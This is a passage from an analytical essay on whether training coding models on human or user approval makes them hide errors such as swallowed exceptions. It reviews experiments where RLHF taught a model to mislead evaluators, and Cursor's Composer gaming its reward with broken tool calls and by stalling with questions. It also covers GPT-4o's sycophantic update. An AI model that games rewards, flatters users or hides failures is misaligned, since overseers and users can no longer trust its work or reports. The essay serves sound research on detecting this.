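If merges were used as a reward, a good program would therefore often score zero because someone else had already solved the problem. This would add a lot of noise to training, but the reward wouldn't favor silent failure unless reviewers rejected loud failures more often than silent ones. That is plausible, since automated tests catch many crashes before a merge, and Abujadallah and colleagues attribute 6.9% of the rejections to failed builds or tests. But studies of merge rates can't confirm it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that several of them describe outcomes without measuring what reviewers object to.

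Repairs made after a merge also give some indication of how much reviewers miss. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in a merged one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

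Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' merges that later needed repair with those that didn't, using four signals a maintainer could see when merging. The distributions were nearly identical. Only the number of commits helped predict later repairs, and only within a given project, where merges with more commits were more likely to need repair.

The repair rates probably also leave out many silent failures, because somebody had to notice each fault before fixing it. Half of the repairs within the 30 days came in the first week. A crash on the order page would bring complaints the same day, while an average that includes a desk priced at 0 could stay in the shop's reports for months.

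## Experiments that train models on approval

Even if raters overlook hidden errors, only an experiment can show that training on their judgments changes the code a model writes. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people approved more of the model's programs after training, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. This supports the general mechanism behind Parris's hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence about swallowed exceptions, which the researchers did not count.

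### A reward that imitates hurried testers

Wen and colleagues started with Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, and trained it to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Ordinary RLHF would next train a reward model on people's verdicts, but no large enough collection of verdicts on programs existed. So the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people judge code. On average, people wrote 2.4 tests per program, and they kept the inputs simple. To match this behavior, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often. A program that passed those two and failed the other 32 would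 earn the full reward.

This reward is based on tests, but it is a fairly good proxy for human approval. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at only 0.63. The full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at 0.49, so the verdicts matched the two easy tests more closely than they matched whether the program worked.

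But neither people nor a reward model read the programs during training, so the reward couldn't favor a program for looking careful. It also gave no credit for merely running without crashing, since a crash and a wrong answer both scored 0. The experiment can instead test whether a reward that checks only a little of a program's behaviour leaves errors in the rest, where people don't notice them.

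### Approval rose, but correctness barely did

The researchers selected ten evaluators from a group of 20 after a trial round. All ten were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and no one judged the same problem twice.

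On a sample of 250 problems, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely increased. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Wen and colleagues measured false positives on the problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs written before training and 47.9% of those written afterward.

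In the pricing example, *d* was the chance that a rater notices a hidden error. The corresponding figure here, the chance that an evaluator rejects a wrong program, fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. So training can lower *d*, which makes hiding errors more rewarding as training goes on.

Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

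The estimated rise in the false-positive rate is rough, though. The sampling plan implies that the false-positive rates are based on about 100 problems. If so, and if we treat the verdicts as independent, the 95% interval for the rise is about 5 to 32 points. The researchers' own test of whether evaluators got worse gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The payment scheme may also have led evaluators to approve more programs they were unsure about. Evaluators earned $2 for answering "unsure", $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence and $2 for an incorrect one, so answering "unsure" never earned more than giving a verdict at 75%. An evaluator who was still uncertain after all their tests had passed therefore had a reason to mark the program correct. Most of the increase in false approvals was at 75% confidence, not 100%. The scheme was the same for both versions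 of the model, so it can't have caused the difference alone, but evaluators might have approved fewer of the wrong programs if they could have answered "unsure" without the risk of earning less.

### How the wrong programs passed inspection

After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. One program from the trained model passed four of the evaluator's tests and received the evaluator's full confidence, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

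The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, while the trained model's passed 32.6%. The starting model's program was clear enough for the evaluator to see that it missed a condition. The evaluator could not follow the trained model's program and instead wrote three tests, all of which it passed.

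No reader was involved in training, so the reward is not direct evidence that the model learned to write confusing code because such code fools people. The confusing code must have been a side effect of something else, such as patching a program until the easy cases worked.

The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem, the starting model's program used `l[ind+1]`, which raises an exception if `ind` is the last position. The evaluator spotted the line and rejected the program. The trained model's program was wrong, but it had no such line and passed two tests.

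Another example concerns a cinema clerk who has to give change to a queue of customers. The starting model's program looked back at the two previous customers' banknotes:

```python
if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25:
```

The trained model's program first checked that there was a customer to look back at:

```python
if i-2 >= 0 and a[i-2] != 25:
```

The starting model's fault was also silent, although Wen and colleagues say its line would raise an exception. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so for the first customer the line would normally read the wrong person's banknote and the program would continue.

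The means that Wen and colleagues describe do not include exception handlers. The closest is the added check, which is good practice in itself. A handler could occasionally have earned reward in these problems. For example, the cinema problem requires a YES or NO answer, so a program that catches every exception and prints NO would pass any easy test whose answer is NO. The researchers did not report how often, if ever, this happened.

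The result does fit Parris's prediction in the broader sense of silent failure. A program that prints a wrong answer instead of raising an exception fails silently, whether or not it contains an exception handler. To measure how often wrong answers replaced exceptions, someone would have to run both models' programs on the APPS tests and count the two kinds of failure separately.

### The same model, rewarded by every test

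Wen and colleagues also trained the starting model with a reward given only when its code passed all of a problem's APPS tests. People then judged its solutions to 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose this time. Across the programming task and a parallel question-answering task, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the original reward. On programming, the evaluators became more confident, and their confidence corresponded more closely to how often they were right.

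This comparison is the strongest causal evidence so far that the source of the reward matters. Both runs started with the same model, which had learned from human-written code, and both used reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. So neither imitation of human code nor reinforcement learning itself can explain why the results differed. Studies of finished models and public repositories can't isolate the reward's effect.

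The comparison also shows that improvement alone does not explain the false positives. As a model improves, its obvious mistakes disappear first, and those that remain are harder to spot. If this were the only cause, evaluators should have struggled more with the model trained on every test, which improved more, but they struggled more with the other model.

The two runs differed in the number of tests behind the reward, 2 in the first and about 34 in the second, not in whether a person or a machine gave it. People who tested programs thoroughly might have produced results like the second run's, and an automatic suite with few tests might have produced results like the first's. The researchers don't report repeating either run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance.

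### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the experiment. They found that, for programming, it gave the model only the first 384 tokens of each prompt, truncating roughly 30 to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens.

Both limits could have enlarged the effect. A model that can't see the end of a problem may miss the rules for unusual inputs, so it could still pass two easy tests but would have little chance of passing all 34. The limit on output favors dense code over helper functions, which might explain some of the loss of readability. It also leaves little room for unnecessary exception handlers, so this experiment was poorly suited to finding them.

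The run rewarded by every test probably had the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why the two runs differed, though they could have made the difference larger. The critics didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation, but they confirmed that the starting model solved about 35% of the problems, much as in the original. They would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programming.

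Their retraining used the question-answering task, where the faults were worse. The model had to answer a question about a story and argue for its answer, and the reward model scored the argument. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never received the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

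Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on the particular model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

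Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in their reward models were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. That defence is reasonable when a hurried rater can't read a long story, but less convincing when the model being trained can't read it either, because developers would normally try to prevent that.

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary RLHF, and they consider the reported effects "likely significantly inflated". The direction of the programming result still looks credible, especially because of the run in which the reward was based on every test. But 18.3 points is an estimate from one small model in 2024, under unusual limits, and it shouldn't be applied to current coding agents.

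### Weak tests without the human evaluators

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with more safeguards. It compares two rewards for the same small coding model on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP collection. One reward required a program to pass the task's original tests, about three per task, and the other required it to pass a separate set of about 105. Zhang chose the main analyses in advance, repeated each run with five random seeds, and scored the results on tasks the model had not trained on.

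The choice of tests made almost no difference to correctness. The model trained on the larger set scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both trained models improved on the starting model.

The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned the reward but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong, while the others had failed because of problems with the tests. However, wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the beginning, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the evidence fits a reward that selects errors the model was already making rather than teaching it new ones.

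This result differs from that of Wen and colleagues, whose weak reward barely improved correctness. One likely reason is that they deliberately used the two easiest tests available, whereas the original MBPP tests were not chosen to be easy. MBPP tasks are also simpler, and Zhang's models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. No one asked people to judge Zhang's programs, so errors could have become harder to notice without correctness falling.

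Selection by reward would make swallowed exceptions more common only in a model that already writes some, as most models probably do. Zhang's result also suggests that a weak reward does not necessarily increase a bad habit over a short training run if better programs earn the same reward.

### AI judges and learned reward models

According to Zhang's summary, Zhou (2026) found something similar when the approval came from an AI model. The study trained a language model on the verdicts of another model, which judged answers without knowing the right one, and the scores became inflated. Scores were also inflated without training, when the experiment kept whichever of several answers the judge rated highest. This held for code as well as competition mathematics. Selection can therefore favor wrong answers that the judge overrates, even if the model has learned nothing about the judge.

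But a learned reward does not have to make code worse. *CodeScaler* trained a reward model to tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running them, using comparisons between programs that another model had produced during reinforcement learning. It reports that models trained on this reward solved more problems than models trained directly on test results. Training on earlier reward models had worked less well than training on tests.

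*CodeScaler* trained its reward model on comparisons based on correctness, whereas RLHF raters may prefer something else. Its result suggests that a model that only reads code can give a useful reward, but it doesn't show what would happen if the comparisons came from people who had glanced at the output. A count of solved problems also doesn't distinguish failed programs that crashed from those that hid their failure.

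*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, reports that developers use preference rewards for subjective qualities such as readability and style, and tests for correctness. This may be one reason it is hard to find experiments that train a coding model on people's actual preferences and then measure correctness separately. Error handling doesn't fit neatly into either category.

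Outside code, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured approval and honesty separately. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's responses got the top satisfaction rating, which was 48% more than before. All four kinds of misleading language it tracked also became more common on a test about products for sale. The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, ranging from about 4% for unverified claims and for paltering (misleading people with true statements) to 9.8% for weasel words. This supports the general claim that training can raise satisfaction and misleading content together. But anyone who reads the answer can see weasel words, and a model that learned to write them hasn't necessarily learned to write bad exception handlers.

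### Training a coding agent on its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and releases it again, as often as every five hours. When Jamie Twiss explained GPT-5's answers to his missing-column test, he assumed training of this general kind, in which code scores well if users accept it.

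In a comparison on live users, two measures of approval improved. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor also runs its own tests on each version before release to catch serious declines, but Jackson and colleagues give no separate figure for correctness.

Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking, neither of which involved hidden errors in code. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it got no negative reward for them. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If anything, that is the opposite of a silent failure, because the user can see that the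 model hasn't written the code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. This is persuasive for failures that users notice, but Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a silent fallback may cause no trouble for much longer. If a user keeps the first version of `get_price` and doesn't complain, both of Cursor's measures improve. Cursor discovered from a sharp fall in the number of edits that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions, but a rise in swallowed exceptions would cause no such fall.

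### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The best-documented case of user approval changing a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

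The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. The same bias can therefore affect both the reward and the evaluation if both depend on whether people like an answer at the time.

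This is good evidence that a reward from users can affect a major commercial model, but OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs-up reward differed, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

The company also reported nothing about error handling or any other change in the model's code. Users can see and enjoy flattery, but they would approve of a swallowed exception only because it prevented a visible failure or made the code look thorough. Short-term feedback might well reward swallowed exceptions anyway, because someone who asks for a pricing function may press thumbs-up as soon as it runs, days before the database first fails.

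## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

None of those training experiments measured how often models swallow exceptions, so several explanations other than reward remain possible. The simplest is that models learned to swallow exceptions by imitating code written by people, who did so long before language models existed.

### People swallow exceptions too

The largest count covers Java. *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions* (Kery, Le Goues and Myers, 2016) analysed about 12.25 million exception handlers from GitHub, leaving out test code. Of these, 12.4% were empty, 10% only printed a trace of the error, at least 10% only wrote to a log and 5% only returned from the function, which together make up about 37%. Some programmers may have kept what their editor suggested, because popular Java editors filled in a handler that prints the trace, with a note to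 finish it later.

Of the exceptions people caught, 26% were of Java's general type `Exception`, and catching that type makes a handler broad. Kery and colleagues read 50 of these handlers. The most common situation was a call to a web server or database, with the broad handler covering any failure. The first version of `get_price` fits this description.

Such handlers can do serious damage. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures that users had reported in five large data systems. Of the 48 that affected all or most users, 92% involved a mistake in handling an error that the software had already signalled, and 25% involved ignoring the error. (They counted a handler that only logs an error as ignoring it.) In one case, the database HBase tried to split a section of a table that had grown too large:

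```java
try {
    split(..);
} catch (Exception ex) {
    LOG.error("split failed..");
}
```

HBase had already removed its record of the old section when the split failed. It logged the error and carried on without creating the new sections, so it lost data. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry the split.

Parris gives an example of a function that reports success after a failed save, which he labels "AI-typical", and contrasts it with a "human-typical" version that raises an exception. But people wrote the HBase handler, so the labels overstate the difference between AI and human code.

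The 92% is a share of catastrophes, so we can infer little from it about how many handlers are bad. To find that out, Yuan and colleagues wrote an automatic checker and ran it on nine systems with 36,745 handlers. They judged 500 of its warnings to be bugs or bad practice, about one for every 73 handlers. This rate is so far below 12.4% partly because the checker skips some harmless cases, such as an empty handler followed by code that checks whether the operation worked.

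Exception handling also varies widely between projects and languages. In *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, de Pádua and Shang (2017) examined nine Java projects and seven in C#, a similar language. In the median Java project, 17.6% of handlers were broad, compared with about three-quarters in C#. One possible reason is that Java's compiler requires programmers to deal with certain exceptions, so editors suggest the specific type to catch. The share of empty handlers ranged from 2.6% in one part of Hadoop, a data-processing system, to 31.2% in the core of Eclipse's Java tools. The ratio of 1.4 that Parris found between AI and human files is small next to that twelvefold range, and could plausibly result from a difference in which human projects a model learned from.

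The human baseline for Python is much weaker. *Exception Miner*, by Souza, Alves and colleagues, found 924 exception-handling faults in Python and 4,859 in Java across 11 projects. But the paper doesn't say how many handlers were checked, and it looked for different faults in each language, so the totals can't show which language has the higher rate. Of the Python faults, 760 came from one project. The study dates from 2024 and covers active projects, so some of the code may be AI-written.

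If imitation is the main cause, a base model should already swallow exceptions about as often as people do in similar code, and the rate shouldn't rise after a reward stage. How the model handles exceptions should also depend heavily on the surrounding file. Kery and colleagues found that two handlers from the same file were 65% similar on average, compared with 18% for handlers from the same project and 7% for handlers from unrelated projects. A model trained to predict the rest of a file would therefore make better predictions by copying earlier handlers.

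Imitation of human code explains changes over time less well. In 2023, ChatGPT mostly left exceptions unhandled, though it had presumably learned from much the same code as later models.

### Tutorials, supervised examples and other models

Models also learn from teaching material, and a lesson about exceptions has to show a program catching one. Souza and colleagues give programs in three languages that are meant to catch the exception from dividing 10 by 0 and print a message. In TypeScript, however, the division gives infinity and raises no exception, so the handler never runs. A model could learn from examples like this to put risky-looking code in a `try` block without learning which operations can fail.

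Teachers don't necessarily recommend the habit. In the Python tutorial *An Introduction to Python Exceptions*, van de Klundert calls catching all exceptions at once bad practice, but also explains that combining `try`, `except` and `pass` lets a program continue. One tutorial is little evidence about tutorials in general, but it shows that a text can contain both the pattern and a warning against it, and a model might reproduce either.

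Supervised examples probably have more influence than tutorials, because developers choose them to show the model what a good answer looks like. If the examples wrap every risky call in an exception handler, the model will learn to do so too. In that case, the increase in silent failures should appear after the supervised stage and before any reinforcement learning. A developer could test this by retraining the model without the examples that swallow exceptions.

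Training on another model's code makes the cause harder to identify. Suppose raters' preferences lead model A to write code that hides errors, and a developer then trains model B on that code. Comparing B before and after its own reward stage would show no effect, because B would already have learned the habit from A's code. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that reward training played no part, when the habit began with A's reward training.

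### Guessing what the caller expects

A model that writes `get_price` often can't see the code that calls it. That code may catch exceptions, or it may rely on getting 0 for an unknown item. The model then has to guess whether to add a handler, and adding one is sometimes reasonable.

Programmers often lack the same information. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017) cites earlier work that put the share of documented exception handling at 20% for infrastructure software, 15% for libraries and 2% for applications. Kery and colleagues suggest that programmers catch `Exception` because it is easy to remember and covers everything, while there are thousands of specific exception types that they rarely see.

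More context helps models write exception handlers. In *CATCHALL*, Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write handlers for code from Android apps and checked 100 cases with tests that trigger the exception. When the model was given only the snippet, 13% of its handlers passed. This rose to 29% when it was also given the surrounding chain of calls, a list of exceptions that each library function might raise, and patterns drawn from similar human-written handlers. With everything except the chain of calls, 23% passed, but with only 100 cases a gap of six points could easily be chance.

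This doesn't show that context makes models less likely to write code that fails silently, because every answer had to be a handler. The tests also favor handlers that do what the original app did. In this trial, Ren and colleagues' method only rethrew the exceptions it caught, and just 9% of its handlers passed. In one case from the WordPress app, Tao and colleagues criticise such rethrowing as lacking "meaningful recovery", since the human programmers had used a fallback. That may be right for a phone app, whose users don't want it to close. But using tests like these as a reward would teach a model to prefer fallbacks to passing errors on. The model would then learn human habits from the tests as well as from the training text.

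Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, removed the code that throws exceptions from 304 Java methods and asked models to restore it, using tests specifying which exceptions each method should throw. One method, for example, has to throw an exception if a program starts the same fax service twice. With only the method and these tests, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B succeeded about 73% of the time and GPT-5 Mini about 83%. With more information about the surrounding code, they reached 86% and 95%. So these models can usually write code that fails loudly, at least when the tests spell out the requirement.

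Missing context explains why a model has to guess, but not why it would favor silent failure. Letting an exception through takes less code and leaves the decision to the calling code, which may have more context. Some other cause, such as human habit or reward, must account for that preference.

If models write error handlers that hide failures mainly because they lack context, they should rarely do so once they can see the calling code or read that it relies on exceptions. If the habit instead came from training that rewarded such handlers whether or not the caller needed them, it should partly persist even with that context.

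### Asking for code that just works

A user who writes "just make it work" may unintentionally lead the model to write code that fails silently. A request for robust code could have the same effect, as may have happened when Ren and colleagues gave ChatGPT a vague reminder. Coding products also add their own instructions, which users often don't see.

Instructions can also be much more specific. One prompt in Tao and colleagues' tool asks the model to derive a general pattern from earlier handlers, and gives a sample pattern that logs the exception and then assigns a default value. A model that follows the sample closely will write a fallback, even if its training would not otherwise have led it to.

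If instructions cause models to write code that fails silently, the same model should behave differently in products that give it different instructions, and it should mostly stop writing such code under a neutral prompt. But models learn to follow instructions during post-training, so a request for robust code might have little effect on a base model and a large effect on the tuned version. Silent failures could then increase after training only because the model had become better at following a request that invites error handlers. A fair comparison therefore also needs prompts that don't mention robustness.

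### Failing to see where an error leads

To recognise that returning 0 from `get_price` is harmful, a model has to work out how the 0 affects the average and then the discounts. It may not trace the effects that far.

People often handle errors badly too. Yuan and colleagues found that developers were good at anticipating errors but often sloppy in deciding what to do about them. The HBase handler looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the program has already removed the old record. In another 34% of the catastrophes, the error handling had complex bugs because developers had not foreseen certain situations.

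Poor foresight should also cause unnecessary crashes. In 8% of the catastrophes, a broad handler shut down the whole system over a minor fault. For example, the developers of a distributed file system wanted its storage servers to stop if their version was incompatible. But the handler caught every error, so a brief fault in the central server shut them all down.

In this sample, ignored errors outnumbered needless shutdowns by about three to one. A tendency towards silent failure can evidently arise without training on raters' preferences, although the ratio might differ in programs that nobody expects to run continuously.

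Problems of this kind should shrink as models become more capable, and should be worse when the harm occurs far from the fault. Twiss's test fits poorly with this, because the newer GPT-5 hid the missing column while the older GPT-4 mostly revealed it. A more direct check would be to ask a model what its own program will do if the database is down. If it correctly predicts the false average, and it wrote the handler anyway, a lack of foresight probably isn't the reason. (It might still have considered the question only when someone asked.)

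### Too much caution

Developers train models to be careful in many ways, and that caution may carry over to cases where it serves no purpose, as with the precautions against impossible failures in *ParanoiaEval*.

If general caution is the whole explanation, models should add more protection of every kind, including backups, extra tests and input checks, and not silent guards in particular. Many of these protections fail loudly. For example, a function that raises an exception when given a negative price is cautious, but it doesn't hide the error.

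Caution is an alternative to the reward hypothesis only if it comes from something other than approval-based reward. If models add checks because raters preferred programs that looked careful, then that reward produced the extra handlers by making the models cautious.

### Reward could amplify a habit that people supplied

Several of these causes can operate together, as when reward amplifies a habit that a model learned from human code. In the earlier invented example with a 1-point advantage and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the habit (its probability divided by the probability of its absence) by about 7.39. The human rates for empty Java handlers can serve as illustrative starting points:

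| Starting rate | Rate after training |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (the part of Hadoop with the fewest) | 16% |
| 12.4% (GitHub as a whole) | 51% |
| 31.2% (Eclipse's Java tools) | 77% |

The same reward adds 14 percentage points in the first case and 46 in the last, but it multiplies the odds by the same factor in all three. This suggests that if training amplifies a human habit, the trained model should swallow exceptions most on the tasks where the base model already did so often. The odds should also rise by a similar factor on tasks where hiding an error gives a similar advantage in reward. If the trained model instead swallows exceptions mainly on tasks where the base model almost never did, amplification of a human habit is a poor explanation.

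### The same tasks at every stage of training

Parris proposes comparing base models with RLHF models. A fuller comparison would give the same programming tasks to a base model and to versions of it after supervised, approval-based and test-based training. The approval-trained and test-trained versions should both start from the same supervised version, because if one were built on the other, it could keep effects of the earlier training.

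Each comparison would help with a different explanation:

| Comparison | What an increase in silent failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Supervised version against base model | The habit came from the supervised examples, or from learning to follow instructions |
| Approval-trained version against supervised version | Raters' preferences encourage it |
| Test-trained version against supervised version | The tests encourage it |
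| Caller's code hidden against caller's code shown | The model is guessing what the caller expects |
| "Make it robust" against a neutral prompt | The instructions invite it |

Every task should include an operation that can fail and a caller that depends on its result, as in the shop's pricing program. Researchers would first run each program normally to check that it works. Then they would deliberately cause a fault, for example by disconnecting the database.

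Ordinary test suites are no substitute, because they trigger too few exceptions. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined the test suites of 25 Python systems and found that only 21.4% of the methods they executed raised an exception. Even in those methods, a median of only 1 call in 10 raised one. Random faults often miss the handlers too. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it. They estimate that running the handler even once would have exposed the mistake in 23% of the catastrophic failures.

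After each fault, the program may recover properly, fail loudly or fail silently. A documented default should not count as a silent failure if the caller can distinguish it from a real result. Researchers should then report both the number of silent failures and their share of all failures, as this invented example with 100 programs per version shows:

| Version | Recovers | Fails loudly | Fails silently | Silent share of failures |
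|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward stage | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| After it, outcome A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| After it, outcome B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The silent share doubles in both outcomes. But in outcome A, the model has only learned to recover from faults that used to crash its programs, and it hides errors no more often than before. The Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis predicts outcome B.

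### Making the comparison fair

Because a base model doesn't reliably answer requests, researchers have to give it the beginning of a file to complete, such as the imports, the function's name and a description of what the function should do. The trained versions can complete the same file, so the main comparison should use this format for every model. Researchers could also give the trained versions ordinary requests to see how much the format matters.

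The beginning of the file must not favor one kind of handler. If it includes a handler that swallows an exception, a base model may write another like it, because handlers within a file tend to be alike. Researchers could leave handlers out of the beginning, or include silent ones in half of the files and loud ones in the other half.

Trained models also tend to write longer programs, which distorts simple counts. Suppose 100 programs from the base model contain 20 handlers, 8 of them silent, while 100 programs from the trained model contain 100 handlers, 20 of them silent. The silent share of handlers falls from 40% to 20%, but the number of silent handlers per program more than doubles. Injecting one fault into the same operation in every program avoids this problem, because each program either reports that fault or doesn't.

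Even without a fault, the base model will probably write more programs that don't work than the other versions will. If researchers excluded these programs, they would be judging the base model mostly on easy tasks, so they should compare the versions on tasks that all of them can solve.

Comparing a base model at one temperature with a trained model at another could also create a difference that training didn't cause. Models choose each token at random according to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how strongly they favor the most likely options. In a simple choice between two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A habit with a probability of 12.4% then falls to about 2%, while one with a probability of 75% rises to 90%.

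Researchers would need only about 290 programs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in silent failures from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if they collected several programs per task, because a model's answers to the same task resemble each other.

### Using models and tests that already exist

Open models with published checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) make this feasible because researchers don't have to repeat the expensive first stage. The published versions of Mellum 2 could help test the claim about test-based reward. Mellum 2's reinforcement learning relied mainly on automatic checks, so researchers would have to train a new version from the supervised one to test approval-based reward.

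Researchers could also adapt existing tasks. Zhong and colleagues have 640 tests that check whether their 304 methods throw particular exceptions. Researchers could hide the tests from the model, describe each method in neutral terms and see whether the model's code throws the exception or silently returns a value. Tao and colleagues have 174 tests for their 100 cases, but the tests would need new scoring rules that don't treat the original app's fallback as the right answer.

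Models may also have seen the original code during training. Tao and colleagues say they guarded against this by excluding projects updated after the models' training cutoff dates. Taken literally, that rule keeps the older projects, which the models are more likely to have seen. Newly written tasks would be safer, especially for telling whether a model is copying a particular handler or following a general habit.

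Even a clear increase in hidden errors after the approval stage wouldn't show which feature of that stage was responsible. To find out, researchers could train two versions from the same supervised model. Raters for the first would see only a normal run of each program, while raters for the second would also see what the program does when the database fails, along with the correct answer. If the first version's code hid more errors, the raters' limited view would be the likely cause, because the human code, supervised examples and instructions would be the same for both.
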